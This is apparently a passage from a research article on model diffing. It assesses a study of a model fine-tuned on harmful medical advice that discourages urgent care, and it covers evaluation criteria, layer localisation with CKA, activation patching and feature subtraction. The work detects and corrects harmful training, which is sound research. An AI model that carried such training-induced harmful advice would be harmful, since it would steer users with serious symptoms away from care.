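| Aligned measurement | Measure both models in the same way | The same medical prompts for both |
| Localisation | Link the change to a part of the model | Layer 22 of 24 |
| Contrastive relevance | Find differences that go with the new behaviour | The word "mild" gained the most influence |
| Robustness | Get the same result after rewording or retraining | Similar layer profiles in three training runs |
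| Specificity | Rule out general effects of fine-tuning | A placebo model trained on correct advice |
| Causal verifiability | Make claims that interventions can test | Activation patching |
| Operability | Identify a way to correct the behaviour | Steering at layer 22 |
| Onset localisation | Find when the cause appeared during training | Not tested |
| Traceability | Link claims to data, prompts and settings | Published code and records |
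| Clarity and calibration | Separate correlation from causal evidence | A label on each kind of claim |

On 93 prompts describing urgent symptoms, the share of answers that recommended urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8% after the harmful training. The placebo model's share was 36.6%, which was not significantly different from the original model's, so fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the drop.

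The two models' activity differed most at layer 22, according to CKA. The researchers label this finding "Correlational" in their report. They then patched the original model's activity at layer 22 into the fine-tuned model, which raised the rate from 10.8% to 22.6%, about 65% of the way back to the original model's rate. Patching layer 3 didn't help.

From this, the report concludes that layer 22 is causally involved. That is reasonable for the activity at that depth, but the patch includes the effects of earlier layers, as in Chaudhury's experiment. Layer 3 is a weak control because the stream there contains the changes from only the first few layers. Reverting layer 22's weights alone would better test whether its own update was responsible, but none of the ten criteria specifically requires this.

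The location also depended on the measure. In three larger models, CKA differed most at the last layer, where patching reproduces the original model's output, so the researchers switched to a version of CKA that weights every dimension equally. It pointed to layer 13 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 15 of 36 for Qwen3-4B. Patching layer 15 in Qwen3-4B produced some garbled answers, so they used layer 13. For Qwen2.5-14B, the new version still pointed to the last layer, and they chose the third-to-last instead. Patching the chosen layer made the answers safer in all three models, but patching at other depths probably would have too.

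Another experiment shows why the criterion of specificity is especially useful. Adding "but it's probably something serious" to the prompts made the original Llama model recommend urgent care more often, but had almost no effect on the model with harmful medical training. A model fine-tuned on creative writing didn't respond significantly to the phrase either, so the weak response can't be attributed specifically to the medical training.

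### When is a name enough?

For many decisions, a developer only needs to know what the model learned, not which layer changed. If an adapter's output indicates that a model discourages people from seeking urgent care, the developer can test for this directly and withhold the model. The developer can also correct the training data and retrain the model. Ciaperoni and colleagues traced one harmful answer to similar training examples that advised people with possible heart attack symptoms to relax and wait.

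Naming a behaviour may not require looking inside the network. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* reports that a language model that compares two models' outputs performs about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. Naming a behaviour correctly is therefore not evidence that a method has found the mechanism behind it. A list of named behaviours can also be incomplete, so it can't show that a model is safe.

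Location matters when a developer wants to remove one behaviour from the weights but keep everything else the model learned in fine-tuning. Reverting the whole delta would also remove the useful training. Subtracting a feature while the model runs can suppress the behaviour, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads them can run the model without the subtraction. In Kassem and colleagues' experiments, subtracting the feature for harmful advice reduced that behaviour less than adding the feature to the original model increased it.

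Even with an exact description of the behaviour, a developer wouldn't know how many updates to revert. In Anand's knowledge-editing experiment, five layers' changes acted together to cause the damage, so a developer would still have had to test the changes in combination to find out which ones to revert.
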